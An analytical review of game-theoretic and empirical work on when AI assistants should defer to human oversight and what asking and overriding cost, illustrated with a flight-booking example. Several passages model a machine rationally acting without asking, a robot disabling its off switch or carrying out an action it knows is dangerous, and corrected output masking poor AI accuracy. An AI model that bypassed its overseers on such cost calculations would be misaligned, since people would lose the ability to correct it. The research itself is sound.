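The Off-Switch Game assigns no cost to questions or overrides. The version below adds k and c as an illustration and is not a result from the paper.

Stopping the action leaves the person with 0 instead of U, so the preference gap G is −U. She stops the action only if −U is greater than c, and she then saves −U − c. The robot's goal is her benefit, so it counts her costs as its own. Deferring beats acting only if

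E[max(−c − U, 0)] > k

When intervening costs her c = 5, she still stops the action worth −30, for a net saving of 25. This happens one time in five, so deferring to her gains an average of 5 before subtracting k, the cost of the question. If k is 6, the cost exceeds the gain, so the robot acts without asking.

| Override cost c | Asking cost k | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
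| 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Any doubt about the sign of U is enough to make the robot defer if asking has no cost. If there is a cost, the robot asks only when the expected loss it could avoid by asking exceeds that cost. At c = 5 and k = 1, it asks only if it puts the probability of the bad outcome above 4%, because 0.04 × 25 = 1. At 3% it goes ahead without asking, even though a rational person is ready to stop it.

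A high cost of asking can also prevent good actions. If the probability of the bad outcome is 0.4, acting is worth −6 on average, so the robot would rather switch itself off than act. Deferring would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 before subtracting the cost of asking, k. At k = 6, the robot drops the proposal without telling her, even though there is a 60% chance she would have wanted it.

The person also has to look at the proposal before she can judge it. Under the two-stage rule, looking is worth 5 to her when c is 5 and the risk is 20%. If m is above 5, she approves without reading, so asking her changes nothing, however small k is. If m is 3, she reads it, but asking is worthwhile only if k is below 2.

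### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends this single decision to a task with many steps. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a layer of software that chooses at each step either to "play", which carries out the agent's proposed action, or to "ask". At the same time, the person chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The proposed action goes ahead unless the software asks and the person oversees, in which case she may keep the action, replace it or shut the system down.

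The person cannot override the machine when it acts without asking. Overman and Bayati ruled this out to represent settings where forcing an intervention is too expensive or impossible, and to isolate what would lead a machine to ask. If the booking assistant worked this way, the traveller could change a flight only if the assistant asked her about it.

The paper's first theorem is about a machine that stops asking in some situation and acts alone instead. It requires the game to be a Markov potential game, in which a single shared quantity, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player changes policy. The person's value then equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the machine's policy. The theorem also requires the ask-burden assumption, which is that this remainder doesn't fall when the machine switches from asking to acting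 alone.

If both conditions hold and the machine doesn't lose from the switch, the person doesn't lose either. Suppose the machine gains 3. The potential then rises by 3 and the person's remainder doesn't fall, so she gains at least 3. But if she enjoyed being asked and her remainder fell by 5, she would lose 2, and the guarantee would fail. Most participants in the experiment by Freundt, Herz and Kopp valued choosing for its own sake, so the ask-burden assumption may not hold for everyone.

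The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the machine and the person the same reward, but this makes the theorem nearly trivial, because anything that benefits one then benefits the other. Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as requirements for a designer to meet, not as facts about people. They also prove a weaker guarantee for players whose rewards each differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step. The person can then lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the machine switches to playing, where γ is the weight on future rewards. With κ at €1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is €400, so small differences in reward could still lead to large losses over a long task.

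The second theorem uses a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action, a cost each time the machine asks and a cost each time the person oversees. If at least one pair of machine and human policies avoids unsafe actions altogether, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is stable, meaning that neither side can reduce the cost by changing its own policy without making the pair unsafe.

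This doesn't rule out a bad outcome that is also stable. In one of their simulations, the penalty is 50 and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Suppose the agent's next action is certain to be unsafe, and ignore everything after it:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Machine plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Machine asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best result by far comes when the machine asks and the person oversees. But if the person always trusts, asking just adds 0.1 to the loss, and if the machine always plays, overseeing does the same. They can therefore get stuck with the machine playing and the person trusting, since neither can improve the result by changing alone. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it compares only safe pairs.

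With these numbers the trap is easy to escape, because the machine does better by asking once the person oversees more than 0.2% of the time. If the penalty were 5 for an unsafe action and 1 for a question, the person would have to oversee more than 20% of the time.

That simulation used an agent trained to cross a grid, with lava added to its usual route after training. The simulated person could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, so she replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Both players started by intervening about half the time, which gave each plenty of experience of the other cooperating. The rate of safety violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the players ended up intervening on 28.2% of steps.

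Overman and Bayati then used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. The user's instructions leave out something important. In one scenario, the user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. Two language models, trained separately on the same reward, played the assistant and the person. On 30 scenarios held back from training, they intervened almost only where it mattered:

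| Average of ten training runs | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Simulated person oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The assistant's rate of asking on safe steps varied from 0% to 19.3% between runs.

This is good evidence that two programs can learn to coordinate without discussing it, but weak evidence about people. No human took part, and Overman and Bayati leave a test with real overseers to future work. The scenarios also guaranteed that the next step would be safe whenever the assistant asked and the simulated person oversaw. She therefore never misread a proposal, and she didn't become less careful over a long session as Anthropic's paid testers did.

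Overman and Bayati say that the Oversight Game addresses when to apply oversight, while other methods infer what the person wants. The game does not learn preferences, and the designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe. The designer could list paying twice for the same room as unsafe, but not taking a 6:10 flight, because that suits some travellers and not others.

### What the robot knows about the shelf

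Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, keeps the same four choices and reintroduces preferences. The person has private knowledge of what she wants, and the machine has private information about how good its proposal is.

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors have found a broken bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken, because the stack will probably topple. She puts the probability of a broken bracket at 30%, so her expected value for the retrieval is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

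Overseeing carries no penalty in this example, but it means taking over the decision without inspecting the shelf. She expects to gain 49 from the retrieval, so she would let it go ahead. Asking her a question carries a penalty of 100, and the robot expects her to approve whatever it asks, so it doesn't ask and carries out a retrieval it knows is dangerous.

The robot is also unsure whether she would want to stop a retrieval from a broken shelf or accept it anyway. Let b be the probability that she would want to stop it. Suppose the two have agreed that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, so she can infer all she needs to know from being asked. When the bracket is broken, asking saves an average of 840b and costs 100, so the robot should ask if b is above 100/840, or about 0.12. Tong sets b at 0.5, so asking gains 320 each time the bracket is broken, or 96 averaged over all retrievals.

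Her own estimate of the danger doesn't affect that threshold, because the robot asks only after it has found the fault. Her estimate matters a great deal if she doesn't treat a question as a warning. She then stops the retrieval only if she already puts the probability of a broken bracket above 430/1,270, or about 34%. With b at 0.5, the average gains compared with never asking are:

| Probability of a broken bracket | What she expects from the retrieval | Gain if a question is not a warning | Gain if a question is a warning |
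|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 303 | 0 | 32 |
| 30% | 49 | 0 | 96 |
| 35% | −14.5 | 112 | 112 |
| 50% | −205 | 160 | 160 |

The avoidable harm occurs when b is above 0.12 but she puts the danger at 34% or less. The robot has information that the retrieval is dangerous, and asking would be worthwhile if she listened, but she wouldn't, so it doesn't ask. Tong attributes this loss to communication that isn't credible.

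A question works as a warning only if the robot rarely asks when nothing is wrong. Suppose 2% of brackets are broken and the robot asks about all of them. If it also asks about more than 4% of the sound brackets, the probability that a bracket it asks about is broken falls below 34%, and she is right to ignore the question. So k understates the harm of an unnecessary question, which also makes the necessary ones less convincing. If a coding agent requests approval for every command, its requests don't help the user identify the dangerous ones.

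Another solution is to let her see the bracket. If she could check it herself and stop the robot in time, looking would be worth 0.3 × 840 = 252 to her, so she would look whenever m was below 252.

### What repetition can repair

If the same fault persists over many retrievals, the operator can learn about it from the damage. In Tong's example, one retrieval is enough. Even the mildest result, a pick that seems normal at first, is twice as likely with a broken bracket as with a sound one. Seeing it raises her probability that the bracket is broken from 30% to 46%, and she would then want to oversee. But learning this way costs an average of 840.

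Subtler faults take longer to notice. Tong proves that the expected number of rounds lies between L/η and (L + M)/η, where L is how far her belief has to move, measured as a change in log odds, η is the average amount of evidence for the fault in one outcome, and M is the most evidence one outcome can add. Suppose a broken bracket only raises the chance of a dropped item from 10% to 20%, and she initially puts the probability of a fault at 10%. Then L is about 1.53, η about 0.044 and M about 0.69, so her estimate would take between 34 and 50 retrievals on average to pass 34%.

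The robot can shorten this by asking, even though she will ignore the question this time. If she knows that it asks only about broken brackets, the question will make her certain of the fault by the next round. Tong shows that if b is above 0.12/γ, or about 0.13 when γ is 0.9, a robot that always asks about broken brackets does better than one that never asks. Tong doesn't compare asking with learning from damage, or determine how best to combine the two.

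Until she starts to oversee, the robot learns nothing about her preferences. When it doesn't ask, it can't see whether she would have overseen, and when it does ask, she trusts it whatever her type. So b stays at its starting value. If b had started at 0.05, a robot that weighed only the current round would have no reason to ask, even with the agreement in place, so it would never receive the override that could have shown that she cares. These results are all mathematical, and Tong reports no experiment with people or robots.

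### Premises behind the claim that an uncertain machine will defer

The claim assumes that the machine's goal is the person's benefit and that its uncertainty matches the evidence. It also assumes that she judges proposals well, that she has all the information the machine has about them, and that the benefit of asking her outweighs the drawbacks. Finally, it assumes that the machine has no better source of information than asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide.

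**Human error.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Human error is a stronger reason not to defer when the robot is fairly sure its action is good. Suppose a person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, regardless of the stakes, and that questions and overrides don't themselves reduce utility. In the example where U is either 10 or −30, with a 20% risk of −30, deferring saves 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 by stopping bad actions and loses 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 by stopping good ones, a net gain of 4.6. If the risk is only 2%, deferring saves 0.54 and loses 0.98, so the robot does better to act alone. A robot that overestimates how often the person errs will therefore act alone in some cases where it should defer.

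The paper's own model is kinder to people, because its errors become rarer as the stakes rise. If U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

σ²R − |μ|P

where R is the average rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as U rises, and P is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the robot is very unsure and she responds strongly to U. It is worth less when the robot has a clear favourite that she often overrules.

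**Private information.** Even a person who never errs may lack facts that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with code to delete some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which version she runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

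| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| She runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks and can't say which code it has, her best response is to refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, while she answers as before. The best policy with a perfectly rational person therefore has the assistant act without asking in some cases, although she sometimes loses 1 as a result.

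If the assistant can also tell her which code it has, always asking is again the best policy, with an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues assume that asking doesn't lower the payoff. If each question lowered it by k, counting the time she takes to read the explanation, always asking would be best only for k below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 2.5, the assistant should ask only about new-style code, and above 2.5 it should never ask.

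Giving the person more information can make a machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who can see only the first digit of her version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If she can see the full number, the best assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. She can judge one type of code reliably, provided the assistant asks only about that type. Garber and colleagues also construct a case in which letting the assistant send one more kind of message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

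In all these examples, the machine acts alone only when doing so raises the payoff it shares with the person. Garber and colleagues warn that this payoff may leave out part of what she cares about. If it does, a machine that follows the formula and doesn't ask removes a chance for her to notice the omission.

**Message costs.** In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the person first sends the machine some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The machine estimates her tastes from these comparisons. It then uses a new recipe, keeps the old one or lets her decide. Whether it should defer depends on its uncertainty, on whether she makes mistakes, and on whether messages cost anything:

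| | Machine certain of her tastes | Machine uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person, free messages | As good as any other choice | Always best |
| Person who makes mistakes, free messages | Never best | Best if she is reliable enough for the machine's level of doubt |
| Either person, costly messages | Never best | Best only if the expected gain covers the cost |

When messages are free, a machine that is certain of a rational person's preferences has no reason to bypass her. Any message cost gives it a reason, because deferring to her requires an additional message that can't change the outcome. Garber and colleagues likewise cite a 2022 analysis by Freedman and Gleave as showing that the original off-switch result depends on free feedback.

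Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people who each sent 30 imperfect comparisons. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of a person's tastes never deferred. They conclude that developers should build AI systems that represent their own uncertainty, though this helps only if the systems estimate that uncertainty accurately.

They treat a failure to defer as disabling the off switch, which is a stronger assumption than the booking case requires. When an assistant pays for a flight without asking, the traveller can still override the booking at cost c if she looks in time.

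Benavoli and colleagues recommend that a person who values her off switch should not penalise messages. Reading them still takes her time, but a developer could leave k out of the machine's objective so that it asks even when including k would have led it not to. This would protect the traveller's off switch, but she would be interrupted more often and might stop reading the questions.

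## Weighing the savings of delegation against what the machine learns

Whether it is worth interrupting the traveller more often depends on how much her answers improve later bookings. The two-stage rule can't account for that improvement, because it applies to each booking separately.

### One sum over every task

Over T tasks, the expected total cost of delegating is

Σ E[Lₜ + mMₜ + kAₜ + cOₜ], for t = 1 to T

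Lₜ is the traveller's loss on task t from getting a worse booking than she would have chosen herself. Mₜ is 1 if she monitors on that task and 0 if she doesn't. Aₜ and Oₜ are defined the same way for a question from the assistant and an override. The tasks are linked because the assistant's chance of making an error depends on what it learned from earlier ones. An override therefore adds c to the sum on the current task and may lower L on every later one.

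The total also depends on whose costs it includes. Suppose c consists of effort e and a fee f. The traveller counts both when she decides whether to change a booking. But if her employer charges the fee and keeps it, the fee only moves money between them, so a total that covers both of them includes only e. A fee that pays airline staff to reissue a ticket still counts, because it covers real work.

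Even a pure transfer can do harm by changing what she does. At the original error rates, with m and c each €1 of time and effort, she reads every booking and corrects the errors, at an average cost of €1.10 a trip. If her employer adds a €9 fee for changes, she stops reading, and the uncorrected errors cost her an average of €1.40 a trip. The employer collects nothing because she never changes a booking, so the fee leaves the two of them 30 cents a trip worse off.

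### How many trips justify the checking

Once the developer has halved both error rates, the traveller stops checking, because checking costs her €1.05 a trip and leaving the bookings alone costs €0.70. But suppose all the remaining errors come from one preference the assistant doesn't know about, and a single override teaches it that preference. After that override the assistant makes no more errors, so she no longer has to check. The chance that she is still checking on trip t is 0.95^(t − 1). Over T trips, she checks an average of 20(1 − 0.95^T) times at €1.05 each, for a total of 21(1 − 0.95^T) euros. Never checking costs 0.70T euros.

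| Trips | Checking until the first override | Never checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €8.43 | €7.00 |
| 18 | €12.66 | €12.60 |
| 19 | €13.08 | €13.30 |
| 50 | €19.38 | €35.00 |
| 100 | €20.88 | €70.00 |

Checking is cheaper from 19 trips on, and its total cost never exceeds €21. If the €1 for changing a booking went to her employer, their combined cost would be lower with checking from 16 trips on.

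She can do better by no longer checking when few trips remain. Each check costs 35 cents more than it is worth on the current trip, but has a 5% chance of saving her 70 cents on every later one. A check is worthwhile if more than ten trips follow, so a traveller with only 12 trips ahead should check the first booking.

A traveller who thinks only about the current trip won't check at all. A subsidy of slightly more than 35 cents a check would make checking worthwhile for her again. She needs at most 20 checks on average, so this would cost her employer about €7. Waiving a change fee would not be enough, because even if changing a booking took no money or effort, a check would be worth €0.70 to her and cost €1.

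The subsidy can make sense even for a traveller who plans ahead, because other people may benefit from what she teaches the assistant. Suppose she takes five trips a year and shares the assistant with 19 colleagues who have the same preference and travel as often. Checking is worthwhile over the company's 100 trips a year, even though it isn't over her five.

Her employer could pay her for overrides instead of checks. She would need €7 per override, because she finds an error in only one booking in twenty. But she could then gain €6, after subtracting €1 for her effort, by swapping a good booking for an equally good one. Similarly, people in the photograph experiment who earned a bonus for deciding alone often submitted the AI's answer anyway. She could also abuse payment for checks by opening bookings without reading them.

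One override will rarely teach the assistant everything. Suppose the errors have five separate causes, equally common and equally costly, and each override removes only the cause behind it. The first check is worthwhile only if more than 50 trips follow. Each lesson makes the remaining errors rarer, so further checking is harder to justify. Looking for a second cause is worthwhile only if more than 85 trips follow, rising to 145 for a third and 620 for the last. With 100 trips ahead, she should remove at most two of the causes and accept the errors from the rest.

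Lessons can also go out of date. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list adapting to changing requirements among the things human oversight makes possible. If there is a 10% chance on each trip that the lesson stops applying and the errors return, one override prevents errors on an average of nine later trips, which is worth €6.30. A 5% chance of gaining that is worth 31.5 cents, less than the 35 cents a check costs, so checking is never worthwhile, however often she travels.

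### Four ways to change the cost

An employer or developer can influence this trade-off by charging for changes, making intervention cheap at first, paying for reviews of random bookings, or making bookings easier to read. The table compares these options over 100 trips, assuming the halved error rates, a single lesson to learn and a traveller who thinks only about the current trip. Booking all 100 trips herself would take €2,000 worth of her time. The savings exclude payments between her and her employer and the cost of building a better display.

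| Arrangement | Saving compared with booking herself | Errors left in her trips | Chance that the assistant learns the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee or payment | €1,930 | 5 | 0% |
| Constant €10 fee on changes | €1,930 | 5 | 0% |
| 36 cents for each check, until the first override | €1,979 | 0 | 99% |
| Paid review of a random tenth of bookings, until the first override | €1,942 | 3.5 | 39% |
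| A display that halves reading time | €1,989 | 0 | 99% |

Every arrangement keeps at least 96% of the saving from delegation, so the choice between them matters little for a single traveller when errors are minor. It matters more if errors are serious or many people share the assistant.

The constant fee makes no difference here because she wasn't checking anyway, but it hurts her at the original error rates. Without a fee, she checks, finds an error within about ten trips on average, and spends time and effort worth €11 in total. With the €9 fee from the earlier example, she never checks, and the errors cost her €140. The fee leaves her €1.29 a trip worse off when one override would have taught the assistant her preference, compared with 30 cents a trip when the assistant learned nothing.

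Making intervention cheap at first works well because what the assistant learns is worth most when many trips remain. The cheap period should end once the assistant has learned, rather than after a set number of trips. If the payments stop after 20 trips, there is a 36% chance that the traveller hasn't yet found an error, and the expected total cost rises from €21 to €34. A high fee afterwards is harmless only if the assistant has nothing left to learn. If the traveller's preferences change, the fee will deter the override that would have revealed the change.

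The assistant learns more slowly from random reviews because they spread the checking evenly over time. Like a query budget, they fix the number of interruptions in advance. Their main advantage is an unbiased estimate of how many errors remain. If they continue after the first lesson, they can also reveal changes in her preferences.

Reviewing a share of the work can also be the best policy when the machine learns nothing from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors lead to further errors. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of one review and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. If errors don't spread, a person should review everything when h is greater than r and nothing otherwise. If they spread at a rate β and h is less than r, the best unreviewed share is

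a = (r − h)/(2βh)

as long as this is no more than 1. With h at 30% of r and β at 1.5, it is 78%, so a person reviews about a fifth of the actions. The parameters are illustrative, but the model gives a reason for partial review that is missing from the booking example, where one bad booking doesn't cause another.

The better display does best in the table. With it, a check costs 50 cents and is worth 65, so the traveller checks without any payment. This assumes that the shorter version includes whatever she would object to and that she reads it just as carefully. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures during delegation, warns that making an agent's behaviour visible isn't enough to ensure effective oversight, because people may still miss important failures. It recommends that users preview a workflow in an interactive "dry run" before the agent carries it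 out. It also suggests that interfaces show how the agent's current behaviour relates to users' instructions, so that they can oversee changes to the terms of the delegation instead of approving individual actions.

### Should users pay to intervene?

The best argument for a charge is that an intervention can impose costs on other people. Suppose each flight change takes €15 worth of a travel agent's time. If the traveller pays nothing, she will make a change that is worth only €10 to her, leaving her and her employer €5 worse off together. A €15 charge makes her take the agent's time into account. The example of keen and mild clients showed that a charge can also help the assistant learn how strongly someone prefers a later flight.

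But her override may also benefit other people, and the charge should reflect that. If it teaches the assistant something that saves her colleagues 70 cents on each of 30 later trips, they save €21. The override costs others €15, so her employer should pay her €6 instead of charging her. Once the assistant has learned the lesson, the €15 charge is appropriate. Nobody knows in advance which override will teach the assistant something, but the calculation supports keeping charges low while the assistant has a lot to learn.

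One argument against charging users to intervene is that supervising an agent already takes effort. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analyses posts by people who use OpenClaw, an AI agent for everyday tasks. It interprets the supervision workload they describe as a burden of delegation itself, not of a particular mechanism such as a checkpoint. What users gained varied, but the workload remained whatever they delegated, so delegating more or less would not remove it. Posts can't show how much time or money supervision takes, and people who write about their agents may not be typical users. Still, a fee for intervening would add to the burden users already bear.

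A fee can also stop people from checking. When it does, the developer loses evidence about the errors they would have found, and can't recover it by refunding the fee afterwards.

These arguments favour charging only for costs that fall on others, such as the travel agent's time, and only when the assistant has little left to learn from the change. They give little support to a fee meant to reduce the number of interventions.

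### Learning from edits while trying to reduce them

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to learn from corrections while reducing their total cost. It studied writing instead of travel, with an assistant that drafts a text the user may edit before using it. Its framework, PRELUDE, measures the cost of each edit as the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) the user must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her version. The aim is to minimise the sum of these costs over all drafts.

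Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model unchanged. For each new document, it finds similar past documents and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone". It combines these into one description and adds it to the instructions for the next draft. If the user makes more than minor edits to the draft, the model writes a new description that would explain them. If she changes little or nothing, CIPHER treats the description it just used as correct and stores it.

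The tests used 200 documents for each of two tasks, summarising texts and writing emails. OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. The table gives the total edit cost in tokens, averaged over three runs.

| Assistant | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Infers one general preference from the first few edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
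| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Knows the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced edits by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant that inferred a single general preference produced worse summaries than one that learned nothing, probably because it applied the same style to news articles and film reviews. So low-effort intervention early on can make later work worse if the assistant generalizes too broadly from it.

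Fewer edits did not always mean that the system had learned the user's preferences better. Of the four versions of CIPHER, the one with the fewest email edits identified the right preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The most accurate version scored 49% but needed one and a half times as many edits. Results varied widely between runs, so the ranking is uncertain, but the number of edits and accuracy are clearly different measures.

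PRELUDE's sum includes c but leaves out m and L. This does little harm in the experiment, because the simulated user checks every draft against her preference and edits it whenever it falls short, however much effort that takes. A person might send a dull email because rewriting it would take five minutes, and CIPHER would then store the preference it used to write that email as correct. An assistant could also lower the sum by writing drafts that people find tedious to edit. Gao and colleagues had three people edit 20 summaries, but told them which preference to apply and to leave a draft alone only if it matched. The three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, and 77% of those by the assistant that knew the true preference.

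*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) argues that the edit penalty is useful only if it correlates strongly with the quality of the inferred preference. The correlation fell when the simulated user always wrote the text from scratch instead of editing the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) trains the model itself, first on recorded edits and then during use. It still uses the number of edits to measure how deficient a response is, and assigns no cost to a response the user leaves unchanged.

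### When human control becomes more expensive

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) simulated how the best division of work changes with the cost of human supervision. In their model, control of a project passes between a person who works with AI suggestions and an AI system that works alone. Each error temporarily makes further errors more likely, and the person's checking weakens this effect. A learning program sets how hard the person should check and how urgently control should change hands, to balance the quality of the project against the costs of operation, checking, handovers and instability.

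The researchers then varied the fixed cost of human operation from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it and trained a new program each time. These are the results when the AI system was in control at the start:

| | 25% cheaper | Baseline | 25% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time under human control | 76.0% | 46.4% | 13.7% |
| Checking effort while in control (maximum 1) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Errors per run | 5.05 | 5.40 | 6.20 |
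| Runs with at least three errors close together | 36.7% | 45.9% | 57.4% |
| Final quality of the project | 1.82 | 1.81 | 1.30 |

When the person started in control, human time fell from 99.6% to 19.1% as its cost rose. The program had her check harder while she was in control, but her total checking effort still fell by about three quarters because she was in control much less.

By contrast, a penalty for each handover tends to keep control wherever it already is. When the penalty doubled, the share of time under human control rose from 58% to 83% in runs that began with the human in control, and fell from 46% to 43% in runs that began with the AI in control. When someone has delegated, the machine starts in control, so a penalty for taking over favours leaving it there.

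The worse results at higher cost are consistent with the objective the program was maximising, in which savings on human work can outweigh a loss of quality. Full-time human control produced the highest quality and the steadiest progress, but it cost more to run and scored lower overall than the mixed policy. Whether the mixed policy is better for the people affected depends on whether the objective gives errors the right weight, which the simulation assumes.

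Yan and colleagues found that a record of earlier errors improved predictions of later ones in real logs from AI agents, but they assumed the effect of checking rather than measuring it. Their simulated supervisor learns of every error immediately, and the AI system never learns from her. If her interventions also improved the system, a higher cost of human intervention would probably do more lasting harm than the table shows.

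### The least oversight that meets a target

A company might prefer to set a quality target and use as little oversight as possible to meet it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, develops this idea mathematically. Let q be the share of outputs that the AI gets right before correction, s the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and p the target. The smallest share of outputs to review is then

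(p − q)/((1 − q)s)

or zero if the AI already meets the target. An AI that is right 55% of the time, with a reviewer who catches 65% of its errors, needs review of at least 85% of its outputs to reach 80%.

An accuracy target may not account for what the assistant learns from review. With the halved error rates, the assistant gets 95% of bookings right. If the traveller's employer sets a target of 95%, the formula requires no review, and the assistant never learns the preference that would have saved her about €49 over 100 trips. A target of 99% would require her to review 80% of the bookings, assuming she catches every error she sees.

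Azevedo also describes "masking", in which corrected output hides how well the AI performs on its own. In his example, the AI is right 67% of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. Someone who looks only at the finished work will overestimate the AI's accuracy by 35% and may give it more freedom than it can handle. In his simulations, a policy based on corrected results granted the AI 36% too much authority. He proposes recording results both before and after correction.

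The simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, including a reviewer whose catch rate never changes. Azevedo acknowledges that he didn't compare the method with strong alternatives or test it in a working organisation. But the distinction between raw and corrected performance doesn't depend on those tests. If the traveller corrects every bad booking, her completed trips will look perfect however many mistakes the assistant makes.

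### When the person's skill declines

A person who delegates tasks may lose skill at them while the assistant learns. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who has many similar tasks and delegates some of them to an AI. Her skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises when she does a task herself and declines when she delegates it. She delegates more as long as the AI outperforms her, and less when she outperforms it.

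If she always delegates the same share of tasks, her skill settles at a single level. If her reliance responds to results, there are two stable outcomes. In one she becomes fully skilled and stops delegating, and in the other she delegates everything and loses her skill. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. For someone whose skill equals the AI's, written θ, it lies at a delegation share of

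(1 − θ)/(1 − θ + Δθ)

where Δ is how fast unused skill fades. With θ at 0.5 and Δ at 2, the boundary is one third. If she starts out delegating 30% of her tasks, she eventually becomes fully skilled. If she starts at 40%, she loses her skill, even though she began equally able.

A better AI system makes complete delegation more likely. If the AI's skill is 0.8, someone with a skill of 0.5 who starts by delegating 30% of her tasks ends up delegating all of them. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually performs worse than she would have without it. This can take a long time when the AI is very capable, and until then delegation may appear to be working well.

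They also consider adding a cost to each delegated task. In their model, a performer's expected loss is the square of the distance between its skill and 1, which is 0.04 for an AI with a skill of 0.8. Adding a cost of 0.21 raises this to 0.25, the same loss as for an AI with a skill of 0.5. The person who starts at 30% then becomes fully skilled again. The cost of delegating encourages her to do more herself, whereas a cost for overriding would discourage her from using the skill she has.

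The model isn't calibrated to real people, and its two extreme outcomes depend partly on its assumptions. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI's output, the low-skill outcome was less severe but didn't disappear. The model also doesn't distinguish checking the work from handing it over, so it can't show whether reviewing bookings would be enough to maintain the traveller's skill. If reviewing isn't enough, m will rise over the years and her corrections will become less reliable, so the arrangement that saves the most over 100 trips may not save the most over 1,000.

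### Why a falling intervention rate is ambiguous

A falling intervention rate looks like progress because people spend less time correcting the machine. In the booking example, three different changes reduce the override rate to zero:

| What changed | Bookings with an error | Cost of errors per trip |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant learned the preference | 0% | €0 |
| Its error rates halved, so the traveller stopped checking | 5% | €0.70 |
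| The cost of a change rose above €4, so she stopped checking | 10% | €1.40 |

A developer who sees only the override rate can't tell these apart. The user could also stop overriding the assistant because she has forgotten how to compare fares or has come to trust it too much.

The simulation by Yan and colleagues contains a similar case. When the researchers made each error less likely to trigger others, reducing the strength of this effect from 1.5 times the baseline to half the baseline, human time fell from 74% to 1%. Errors rose from 5.1 to 5.6 a run, because the reduced supervision outweighed the improvement in the system. Conversely, a better display can raise the override rate from zero to 5% without any change in the assistant, because the traveller has started reading her bookings again.

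Some ways of measuring success make this problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of AI agents largely judge them by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. The index proposed in *Avatar Intelligence* includes oversight, but only as a penalty. People's effort should count against a system, but if two systems produce equally good results today, the one with less supervision scores higher, even if the other is learning from people's corrections.

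To interpret a falling rate, a developer needs to know how many of the bookings that nobody changed contain errors. A paid review of 50 of them, chosen at random, would cost €50 in reading time. If 10% of these bookings contained errors, the review would have only a 0.5% chance of finding none. If 5% did, that chance would be about 8%.
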